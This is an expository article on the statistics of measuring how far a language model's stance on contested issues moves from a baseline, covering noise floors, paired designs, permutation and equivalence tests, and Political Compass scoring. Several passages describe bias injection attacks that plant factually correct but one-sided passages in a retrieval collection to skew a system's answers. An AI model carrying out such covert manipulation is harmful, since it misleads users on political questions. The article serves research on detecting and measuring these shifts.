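# Measuring how far a language model's answers shift in stance from a baseline

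## What counts as a shift, and what the baseline is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these models about abortion, taxes, immigration and other contested issues. Giving a model different documents or instructions, or training it further, can change the stance of its answers. Computer security researchers study these shifts because an outsider may cause them on purpose, while political bias researchers study them because developers and users may cause them unintentionally. Both groups ask the same questions with and without the new documents, instructions or training, and compare the answers.

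### One question, two answers

*Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) shows two answers to the question "Should stricter carbon emission regulations be imposed?" from a system that looks up documents before it replies. The system produced the first answer using only its ordinary documents. It produced the second, which was skewed, when its collection also held factually correct passages that argued only one side. Two such answers can differ in several ways that are useful to distinguish.

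*Stance* is the side an answer takes on a stated proposition, from opposing through neutral to supporting. The proposition in this case is that governments should impose stricter regulations, so an answer that ends by recommending them supports it. A score of zero could mean that an answer is balanced or that it is unclear. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025), a study of models with a search tool, separates the two by sorting answers into supportive, critical, balanced and unclear. A balanced answer acknowledges evidence on both sides, while an unclear one takes no position or goes off topic.

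*Ideology* is a pattern of stances across many questions, which researchers usually summarise as a position on a left-right or similar scale. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test questionnaire and placed them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). One answer about carbon rules cannot establish a model's ideology, and it may be weak evidence even when combined with other answers. When Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on policy issues, the main division was between liberals and conservatives, but positions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it.

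*Framing* is the selection, order, emphasis and wording of considerations in an answer. It can change while the stance stays the same. For example, two answers might both favour stricter carbon rules, but one might emphasise flood damage and the other the harm the rules would do to steelworkers. Framing can also make an answer with no stated stance sound as if it had one. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that avoids the question of how much of a budget should go to schools by replying that the current share is 30%. Some readers will take that reply as an endorsement of the figure.

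Factual accuracy is separate from stance. Wu and Saxena ran an automatic fact-checking tool over the sentences of the added one-sided passages and of ordinary ones. The tool could not reach a verdict on about seven in ten sentences of either kind. Among the rest, it found support for 73% and 79% in the two one-sided sets, and 63% in the ordinary passages. The tool judges sentences out of context and makes mistakes, so this hardly shows that the one-sided text was more accurate, but it does show that a check for falsehoods would have missed the change. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, had two people inspect 252 of the 588 documents in a similar experiment. After review and adjudication, all 252 were judged both verifiable and clearly one-sided.

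### What can alter an answer

Some changes alter only what the model reads. The operator of a chatbot can rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. A user or researcher can assign a *persona*, a description of someone for the model to play. Documents that the system fetches can introduce arguments that the model would not have produced on its own. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on selected examples, changes the model itself by altering the numbers it uses to compute all its answers.

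Fetched documents matter in many of the attack studies, so their route into an answer deserves a closer look. *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means answering with passages fetched from a document collection and placed in the model's prompt. Its purpose is mostly practical, since it gives a model access to recent or specialised material that its training did not cover. To find suitable passages, the system uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together; the program that Yang and colleagues used for this step produces 1,024 numbers per text. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance, computes another for the incoming question, and compares them. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

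$$\mathrm{Sim}(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert},$$

where $E(q)$ and $E(d)$ are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system then takes the few passages with the highest values (five, in both of these studies) and puts them in front of the model together with the question.

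This procedure does not account for which side a passage takes. Passages for and against stricter carbon rules can both be very close to the question, because both are about carbon rules. All five selected passages may therefore take the same side, and a model that follows its documents faithfully will tend to lean the same way in its answer.

### The subtraction and what it leaves open

The *baseline condition* is the model answering with nothing altered; in attack studies, it is the unattacked system. The *altered condition* is the same model answering the same questions after the change under study. If $S$ is a rule that turns an answer into a number, the *signed shift* is

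$$\text{shift}=S(\text{altered answer})-S(\text{baseline answer}).$$

On a scale from −1 (opposing) to +1 (supporting), an answer that goes from +0.2 to −0.3 has a signed shift of −0.5. The *absolute shift* is 0.5, the size of the difference with its direction dropped. The distinction becomes important once there are many questions. If half of them move by +0.5 and half by −0.5, the mean signed shift is zero and the mean absolute shift is 0.5, so one figure suggests that nothing happened and the other suggests a large effect. (Absolute shifts also pick up chance variation between runs, which can only add to them.)

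Dropping the sign of a shift can hide a failure. Bernardelle and colleagues added the label "left-libertarian" to the personas they gave to seven models. Qwen2.5-7B moved the furthest along the economic axis, by 2.83 points, but to the right. In a list of absolute shifts, it would appear as the model that responded most strongly to a left-wing label. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) addresses this by reporting both the average absolute difference and the share of questions on which the model moved towards the argument it had read. Wu and Saxena used an absolute difference in an earlier version of their paper but keep the sign in the current one.

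Even with its sign, a shift means little until one knows the scale, the questions and what stayed fixed between the two conditions.

The scale comes from $S$. Yang and colleagues had a *judge* (a language model or trained classifier that scores answers) label each answer as pro, neutral or con, and counted these as +1, 0 and −1. Wu and Saxena use a *polarization score*, the position of a text's embedding along an axis fitted to passages that take different sides of one question. A shift of 0.3 on one of these scales has no fixed equivalent on the other. The starting point also matters, because a shift is positive both when an answer hardens from mild to strong support and when it softens from strong to mild opposition. *Stance Drift* (2026), which studies how a message's stance changes when AI mediates the communication, therefore sorts changes into polarization, moderation, moderation to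 neutral, flipping and departure from neutrality. Polarization was more common than moderation in all nine models for which it gives this breakdown, a pattern that an average of signed shifts could easily hide.

The choice of questions can make the same manipulation look strong or weak. Wu and Saxena found larger shifts on 452 open-ended, controversial questions than on two collections of narrower questions, because a nearly closed question leaves little room for honest disagreement. Some questions also drop out because they have no valid answer. Yang and colleagues exclude refusals, answers that a content filter blocked, and cases where they could not read the judge's output, because counting these as 0 would pull the score towards the middle without any change of stance. When they compare two conditions, they use only questions with a valid answer in both. This seems right, but it means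 that a change which mainly makes a model refuse more often will hardly register as a shift, so refusals need to be counted separately.

Ideally, everything stays fixed except the thing under study. Yang and colleagues tested a correction for one-sided retrieval that has two parts: a more even choice of documents and an added instruction to weigh both sides. The instruction alone moved the average score closer to 0 by 0.019 to 0.130, and the new choice of documents alone moved it closer by 0.186 to 0.287. If they had only tested the two together, they could not have told that the documents accounted for most of the effect.

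### Why a baseline instead of a neutral point

Measuring how far an answer lies from neutral, instead of from a separate baseline, requires a reason to treat some point as neutral. Yang and colleagues more or less take this approach, using 0 on their scale as the reference. Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral point exists on the political spectrum, because the moderate views between left and right are also a political position, and declining to take a position favours whichever side is already stronger. Stray and colleagues add that researchers who give political questionnaires to models have not argued that a test's zero point, or the spread of opinion in the population, is neutral.

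Wu and Saxena define the shift only by comparing the system before and after the added passages, and they remark that this needs no consensus on what a neutral position is. They object to an outsider covertly changing the mix of views, whichever way it moves. Two people who disagree about what a fair answer on carbon regulation would be can still agree that the answer has moved, and in which direction.

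The drawback is that the baseline may itself lean, so a model can lean heavily and still show no shift. *MillStone* (2025) gave models each neutral prompt 15 times, without supplying arguments for either side. Every model tested on the full set of issues gave "pro" answers more than half the time, with a high of 78.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. ("Pro" means in favour of the proposition as worded, so this is not a lean to the left or right.) Stray and colleagues had people rate default answers from five models and found that those of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased the liberal side more than the conservative side, while Grok's did not on average.

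A shift can also be an improvement, so not every shift is a bias. Stray and colleagues collected approval ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and conservatives' approval of GPT's default answers was 0.12 lower than liberals'. When the researchers instructed the same model to give each side a short paragraph, the gap shrank to 0.01. These ratings measure approval rather than stance, but the example is still relevant because the instruction shifted the answers away from the default and towards balance.

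The two ways of measuring can give different values for the same result. In one test, Yang and colleagues filled the collection with documents on the opposing side, and the average score fell to −0.325. Their correction raised it to +0.019. On the questions valid in both conditions, the signed shift was 0.351, but the distance from 0 shrank by only 0.313 because the score crossed 0 and ended slightly positive.

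How much the choice matters depends on the unaltered model's stance. Yang and colleagues ran their test in both directions at four strengths, and the scores were nearly symmetric around 0, from +0.115 and −0.129 at the weakest to +0.373 and −0.325 at the strongest. The midpoints all lie between about −0.01 and +0.03. If the two sets of documents had equally strong effects, the unattacked system probably scored near 0 on these questions, and using a baseline would have given similar results. Using one would make a noticeable difference for the models in *MillStone*, which lean strongly towards "pro".

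Stray and colleagues propose defining the neutral point as the answer that opposing groups approve of equally and as highly as possible. This seems reasonable, though applying it takes thousands of human ratings. It also applies only to questions of value, so their issues include whether to favour carbon taxes but not whether climate change is occurring. On a factual question, an answer that moves towards the middle may simply have become less accurate.

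### Different baselines answer different questions

Even when a measure doesn't require people to agree on what is neutral, they still have to agree on what "nothing altered" means, and it could mean several things for the carbon question.

One is the model with no documents at all. *MillStone* and *Echoes of Agreement* both start from something like this, asking for the model's view before it has read any arguments. A shift from there shows what reading the material did compared with the model's unaided answer. Wu and Saxena instead compare with clean retrieval, where the model reads documents from the collection as it stood before the attack. That isolates the added passages. The two baselines are related by simple arithmetic:

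$$S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{no documents}}=(S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{clean}})+(S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{no documents}}).$$

Suppose a model scores +0.4 on carbon regulation without retrieval, +0.1 with clean retrieval and +0.4 under attack. The shift measured for the attack is +0.3 if the baseline is the score with clean retrieval, but 0 if the baseline is the score without retrieval.

Clean retrieval is no more neutral than the unaided model. Wu and Saxena found that unattacked answers scored close to the passages behind them, so this baseline largely reflects whatever the collection contains. The baseline may also depend on who is asking. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tested retrieval systems with questions that revealed the asker's politics. Every system favoured articles from the asker's own side, including when paired questions had the same topic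 and framing. Questions worded as a committed environmentalist would word them may therefore produce a different baseline from neutrally worded ones.

When a study uses personas, the baseline can be the model with no persona or the model with a persona. Bernardelle and colleagues record both, but they measure the effect of a political label against the same personas without the label. Qwen2.5-7B's shift to the right is therefore a shift from its position with those unlabelled personas. The distance between the labelled persona and the plain assistant is a separate measurement, and perhaps a more relevant one for someone worried about what ordinary users see.

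An earlier version of the model is the loosest of these baselines, because any difference combines the effects of everything the developer changed between releases and can't be attributed to any one change. Bernardelle and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, and found that the share of the political map their answers covered across all personas fell from 49.06% to 46.44%.

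Some studies compare two altered conditions with each other instead of with a baseline. The main analysis in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares questions worded to favour one side with questions worded to favour the other, but the paper also measures each against a survey baseline. Across nine models, "pro" wording moved stances by +0.74 points from that baseline and "anti" wording by −0.23. The direct comparison gives only the total gap of 0.97 points, so the baseline is needed to see that about three quarters of it came from the "pro" wording. It isn't possible to tell from the study's design whether the models' own starting positions are the reason.

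## Telling a shift from chance variation

A model will often give two different answers to the same question, and a judge may score them differently. Scores in the baseline and altered conditions would therefore differ somewhat even if the alteration had no effect. The *noise floor* is the shift between two runs of the baseline condition. To find it, researchers run the whole baseline procedure twice, including any document retrieval and the scoring, and compare the two runs as if one were the altered condition. If the model runs on a company's servers, the two runs should be as far apart in time as the baseline and altered runs, because the company may update the model in between.

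Most of the relevant statistical work comes from research on testing models' abilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the theory for "evals", the question sets developers use to score their models, and several later papers extend or dispute it. The formulas also apply to stance because they only need a number for each answer, but the empirical findings may apply less well, since most come from questions with right answers.

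### What makes a score vary

The score of one answer to question $i$ can be written as

$$Y_i=\mu+\alpha_i+c\,\delta_i+\phi+\varepsilon+\lambda.$$

$\mu$ is the average baseline score over all questions, and $\alpha_i$ is how far question $i$ usually lies from that average. The condition $c$ is 0 for baseline and 1 for altered, so $\delta_i$ is the true shift on question $i$. The remaining terms are the effect of the prompt's wording ($\phi$), random sampling ($\varepsilon$) and the judge's error ($\lambda$). This model simplifies one from Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and adds a term for the condition.

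Sampling is random because a model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each according to probabilities it has computed. Bernardelle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's measured political position also depended on how the researchers phrased the prompt and on whether the model chose from fixed options or answered freely.

A study has to vary these sources separately to tell them apart. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each question with 10 random seeds and one wording, and then with 30 wordings and no random sampling. When a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the paper leaves the sampling variation undefined, because a value of zero would make refusal look like perfect consistency. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses only one run per question and wording, so its estimate of the effect of wording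 includes any variation between runs, and the paper treats that estimate as an upper bound.

The relative sizes of these sources of variation depend heavily on what is being scored. Messing had three judges rate the safety of 141 chatbot answers. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and their disagreements about particular answers made up another 16.7%, while prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling with the same model and prompt explained 11%. For fluency, repeated sampling explained 34%. These figures are a poor guide to stance, so a study of stance needs its own small pilot.

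### Why temperature zero is not enough

*Temperature* is a setting that controls the randomness in how a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Answers can still vary at this setting, so a remaining difference is not necessarily a real shift in stance.

Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same sums in the same order give the same result every time, so rounding causes variation only when the order changes. The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect how the software splits up its sums. The model's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server is. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some serving systems have begun to adopt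 software that avoids this dependence, but a researcher who rents access to a model usually can't tell whether it is in use.

The changes in probability are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied on a set of competition maths problems. With a common 16-bit number format, the average standard deviation was between 0.003 and 0.006 for four models at three batch sizes. At temperature zero, variations this small change which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. But a long answer contains many tokens, and one different word near the start can change everything after it. Messing cites accuracy scores with standard deviations of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

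Above temperature zero, rounding adds a little to the sampling variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model's probability is split fairly evenly between "agree" and "disagree" on a contested question, both tokens are in the second range, so rounding probably affects questions about stance more than easy factual ones.

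Temperature zero can also distort the measured shift. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single token, and the model supports a proposition 90% of the time before an alteration and 60% of the time after it. At temperature zero it supports the proposition both times, so the measured shift is zero. If the share instead falls from 55% to 45%, the model goes from always supporting the proposition to never supporting it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, for much the same reason. In one of his examples, the probabilities of a "true" answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and going from temperature one to zero triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Collecting more answers per question can't reduce the variance between questions.

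It seems better to keep the temperature that users get and ask each question several times. If the answer is a single token and its probability is available, the researcher can use that probability as the score, which removes the variation from sampling.

### Pairing the two conditions by question

In a *paired design*, the model answers the same questions in both conditions, and the analysis starts from the difference on each question:

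$$D_i=\delta_i+(\varepsilon_i'-\varepsilon_i)+(\lambda_i'-\lambda_i),$$

where the primes mark the altered condition. The question's usual score $\alpha_i$ has dropped out. So has the effect of the wording, provided the prompts match, and so has any lean that the judge applies equally to every answer.

The gain from pairing can be large, because questions about abortion and about road tolls may have very different usual scores. If the scores in the two conditions have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance of the mean difference by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example for this case gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compared paired and unpaired designs on real evaluation data and found the paired design more precise in nearly all cases.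 In a study of shifts, the correlation is probably high because both sets of answers come from the same model.

Pairing does not remove an error that differs between the conditions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues in a text moved models' labels by 12 to 13 points. If an alteration leads a model to cite more official-sounding sources, a judge with this weakness might report a shift in stance when only the sources have changed. The wording of the question can cause a similar problem, since an alteration may have a strong effect with one phrasing and hardly any with another.

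Adding more questions doesn't help with either problem. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and a single prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt. In his safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. These results concern the level of a score, so they probably overstate the problem for shifts, where the constant part of the judge's error cancels. However, Messing's model has no term for a judge that reacts differently to different systems, and pairing doesn't remove that error.

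Adding judges and prompt wordings is the obvious remedy and may not cost much. On the safety data, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one prompt and one judge.

### The question is the unit of analysis

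Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If the model happens to hold an unusual view on one question, all ten answers to it will probably share that view. Miller therefore recommends averaging the answers to each question first and computing the standard error from the question averages. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers per question in each condition, the standard error of the mean signed shift is

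$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true shifts $\delta_i$ across questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one answer, including the judge's random error. Adding questions reduces both terms, while adding answers per question reduces only the second. *MillStone*'s 15 repeats of each neutral prompt make the score for each prompt more precise, but they do not add prompts.

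This assumes that the questions represent a larger population of similar ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about one set of questions can leave out the variation between questions. This might apply to an audit of a fixed list of ballot measures, but the result would not support a claim about how the model handles politics in general.

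Questions can also come in groups. If 40 questions all concern carbon rules, one persuasive document might shift the answers to all of them, so the topic is closer to being the independent unit than the question is. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for this grouping. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, resamples whole programming problems for the same reason. One of its two competitions has only 10 problems, so significance tests on that competition have little power, even though each problem has solutions in several languages.

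### How small a shift 100 questions can reveal

Suppose a study scores stance from 0 (opposing) through 1 (neutral) to 2 (supporting), asks 100 independent questions once in each condition, and finds that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. For whole-number labels and a mean shift of zero, this is what one would see if a quarter of the answers moved by one step, equally often up and down. The standard error is

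$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}}=0.05,$$

and the 95% confidence interval is the observed mean plus or minus $1.96\times0.05$, or about 0.10. An observed shift of +0.08 would have an interval from about −0.02 to +0.18, so it would be compatible with no shift.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a shift of a given size when it really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true shift has to be about

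$$(1.96+0.84)\times0.05=0.14.$$

The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed for the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time. A shift of 0.14 corresponds to a net 14 of the 100 answers moving one step in the same direction. Detecting a shift of 0.05 with the same power would take about 785 questions.

Repeated answers can help, depending on where the variance comes from. Suppose the variance of 0.25 consists of 0.05 from real differences between questions and 0.20 from noise. With five answers per question in each condition, the variance falls to 0.09, the standard error to 0.03 and the smallest detectable shift to about 0.08. Unlimited repeats would lower that shift only to about 0.06. An analyst who mistakenly treated the 500 pairs of answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.03.

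Wang found that noise from repeated sampling is typically larger than variation between questions ($\omega^2$) when one compares models on the same test. On a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect. A change that moves some stances a lot and leaves others unchanged would increase $\omega^2$, and averaging would then help less.

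The interval above relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation needs a few hundred questions to work well. In their simulations of right-or-wrong scores for a single model, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That error is modest, so the calculation above is probably still good enough for planning with 100 questions. However, the calculation fails badly at the extremes. If none of the 100 labels changes, the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, even though an alteration that changes up to about 3% of such labels could have produced this result.

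### Why absolute shifts need more than a subtraction

An absolute shift is above zero even between two untouched runs. Suppose every score consists of a true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two baseline answers then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The average absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the noise floor is

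$$E|D|=\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13\,\sigma.$$

Adding questions makes the estimate of this value more precise but does not lower it. Averaging $K$ answers per question lowers it by a factor of $\sqrt K$, so absolute shifts from studies with different numbers of repeats are not comparable.

It may seem natural to subtract the noise floor from the absolute shift in the altered condition. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, do so for their adjusted average stance variation, where the value to subtract is about 0.24. But the noise does not simply add to a real shift. If the true shift is $\delta$ on every question, the average absolute difference is

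$$E|D|=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}+\delta\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where the error function, erf, gives the probability that the noise in the difference is smaller than $\delta$. For $\delta=\sigma$ the first term is 0.88σ and the second is 0.52σ, which makes 1.40σ. Subtracting the noise floor leaves 0.27σ, about a quarter of the true shift.

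| True shift | Average absolute shift | After subtracting the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13σ | 0 |
| 0.5σ | 1.20σ | 0.07σ |
| 1σ | 1.40σ | 0.27σ |
| 2σ | 2.10σ | 0.97σ |
| 3σ | 3.02σ | 1.89σ |

The subtraction understates real shifts because noise makes a real difference look smaller about as often as it makes it look larger, whereas with no real shift, noise can only raise the absolute difference above zero. The understatement is proportionally largest for small shifts, where the correction matters most. Stance labels with three values aren't normally distributed, so the figures in the table don't apply to them exactly, but the same problem arises.

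Squared differences work better because the noise can be subtracted out. The average of $D^2$ is $\delta^2+2\sigma^2$ in the altered comparison and $2\sigma^2$ between baseline runs, so subtracting the second from the first gives exactly $\delta^2$ if the noise is the same in both conditions.

### Finding shifts that cancel

The mean signed shift doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative noise average out. Real shifts in opposite directions also average out, but the spread of the differences reveals them. The variance of the differences is $2\sigma^2$ between two baseline runs and $2\sigma^2+\omega^2$ between the altered and baseline conditions. Subtracting the first from the second gives $\omega^2$, the variance of the true shifts.

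Suppose the noise is the same as in the earlier example, where $2\sigma^2=0.20$, and the alteration moves the scores on half the questions by +0.4 and on the other half by −0.4. The mean signed shift is zero, but the variance rises from 0.20 to 0.36. With normal noise, 100 questions and no run shared between the two comparisons, chance alone would rarely produce a variance ratio above about 1.5, and here it is 1.8. For scores that are far from normal, a permutation test is safer. The researcher takes two baseline runs and one altered run, repeatedly shuffles which of the three answers to each question counts as the altered one, and checks how often the variance rises as much as in the real data.

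An alteration could also increase the variance by making the model less consistent without moving its average stance on any question. The solution is to run the altered condition twice as well:

$$\omega^2=V_{\text{altered–baseline}}-\tfrac12\left(V_{\text{baseline–baseline}}+V_{\text{altered–altered}}\right).$$

Each $V$ is the variance of the differences between two runs. Wang similarly splits the variance of a difference between two models into a part from the questions and a part from repeated sampling.

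Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply a similar comparison to whole answers, without a stance score. They draw several answers to one prompt before and after a change and turn each answer into an embedding. They compare the similarities among the baseline answers with the similarities between baseline and altered answers. To test whether the two sets differ by more than chance, they shuffle the answers between the conditions. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be wrong, since every answer contributes to many of them. The test can detect a change that nobody thought to score. However, it doesn't show which way the answers shifted, and it may respond to a change of vocabulary or topic when the stance has stayed the same.

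### The sign-flip permutation test

If an alteration has no effect, the two answers to a question are interchangeable, and each could just as well have come from the other condition. Swapping them reverses the sign of the difference and changes nothing else. The sign-flip test uses this to work out which mean shifts chance could produce. It gives each $D_i$ a random sign, recomputes the mean, and repeats this many times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 repetitions and computes the p-value as

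$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:|T_b|\ge|\bar D|\}}{B+1},$$

where $\bar D$ is the observed mean, $T_b$ is the mean after the $b$-th round of random signs, and $B$ is the number of rounds. The added 1 keeps the p-value from being exactly zero, which no finite number of rounds could justify.

The test does not require normal data, so it suits stance labels. With few questions, a program can go through every pattern of signs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this for up to 12 questions, or 4,096 patterns. It also reports a confidence interval for the mean difference. With only five questions, the p-value can't go below 0.0625, because even if all five answers shift in the same direction, however far, two of the 32 patterns are at least as extreme as the real one.

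An older alternative, the sign test, only counts how many questions moved up and how many moved down. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on detecting outliers in tables, prefers sign flipping because it accounts for the size of each difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test falls between the two because it uses the ranks of the sizes instead of the sizes themselves. These tests could give different results when the stance moves slightly up on many questions and sharply down on a few, so the researcher should decide beforehand which kind of change matters. When questions are grouped by topic, sign flipping should give all the differences within a topic the same random sign.

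### Effect sizes and many topics

With enough questions, even a tiny shift becomes statistically significant. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on training models in many languages, therefore also reports Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. By convention, values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

In a paired design, $d$ can be calculated by dividing the shift by more than one standard deviation. If the shift is 0.14 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by that gives $d=0.28$. Dividing the same shift by the standard deviation of the scores across questions, if that is 0.8, gives 0.18. The version based on differences also depends on the number of repeats. In the earlier example, averaging five answers per question reduced the standard deviation of the differences to 0.3, which would raise $d$ from 0.28 to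 0.47 even though the model's behaviour is the same. A paper that reports $d$ should specify which standard deviation it used and also give the shift in the original units.

Many studies also look for shifts on particular topics. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't below its threshold. Researchers should decide in advance which tests to count together. *PerfArena* applies the correction within stated families of tests, such as its comparisons of 78 pairs of models on one metric.

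The correction makes it harder for a small study to detect shifts on individual topics. If the 100 questions cover 20 topics with five questions each, the standard error for one topic is 0.22, and the smallest detectable shift is about 0.63 even before any correction. A sign-flip test needs at least ten questions to reach the first threshold of 0.0025, so it can't reach it with five. Such a study can give some evidence about the average shift but very little about which topics moved.

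### Testing a claim of no shift

A result that isn't significant does not show that nothing changed, since the study may have been too small to detect a change. Rauba and colleagues similarly note that failing to find a difference with their test means only that none was detectable with the chosen measure of similarity.

An *equivalence test* can support a claim of no meaningful shift. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest shift in either direction that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the true shift lies between the limits this sets. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between the limits.

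In the 100-question example, the 90% interval is the observed shift plus or minus 0.08. If the observed shift is 0.03, the interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.11. The shift is not significantly different from zero, but the interval extends past the margin of 0.10, so a shift larger than the margin can't be ruled out. With 400 questions and the same observed shift and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.01 to +0.07. That is within the margin, so the claim of equivalence would hold.

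The margin depends on how large a shift must be to matter to readers or to the developer, which statistics can't determine. Using the noise floor as the margin would be a mistake, because more noise would then make it easier to claim that nothing had changed. The margin also determines how many questions the study needs. With a margin of 0.10, the 100-question study has only about a 28% chance of passing the equivalence test, even if the true shift is zero. It would need about 214 questions to have an 80% chance.

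## Questionnaires with fixed answer options

Fixed answer options let researchers identify a model's stance without having to judge a text. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, a website that has existed since 2001. It has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and the possible answers are strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. The answers give a position between −10 and +10 on each of two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

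### From answers to coordinates

The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the returned scores. On 50 held-out sets, the typical error was about 0.003 points. The reconstructed formula uses 18 statements for the economic axis and 43 others for the social axis, and gives one statement no weight. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different reconstruction, with 17 economic and 45 social statements.

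Each coordinate is a sum,

$$C=c+\sum_i w_i(a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer to statement $i$, $w_i(a_i)$ is the number of points that this answer is worth, and $c$ is a constant. In the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues, going from one extreme answer to the other moves the coordinate by 1.11 points for an average economic statement and by 0.47 points for an average social one.

Suppose the free-market statement has the average economic weight, its four answers are evenly spaced, and agreement counts as right-wing. Each step is then worth 1.11/3 = 0.37 points. If the model disagrees with the statement in the baseline condition, agrees with it in the altered condition and answers everything else as before, its economic coordinate moves 0.37 points to the right. The constant and the unchanged answers drop out of the subtraction:

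$$\Delta C=\sum_i\left[w_i(a_i')-w_i(a_i)\right].$$

A shift of 3.7 points therefore corresponds to about ten one-step changes among the 18 economic statements. (This is only a rough guide, since the real weights run from 0.75 to 1.38 and the steps are not always even.)

The economic axis is noisier than the social axis because it has so few statements and each one carries a lot of weight. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points and its social score about 1.2. The difference between the economic scores of two such runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so one run before an alteration and one after it are very weak evidence of whether a model that mostly guesses has shifted.

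The social axis has a different weakness, which is that its statements are unbalanced. Agreement counts as left-wing for nine economic statements and as right-wing for the other nine, but the social statements split 12 to 31. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks "strongly disagree" lands 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis and at 0.0 on the economic one. Based on the average weights, making a model one step more agreeable on every statement would move it about 3 points on the social axis without changing its politics.

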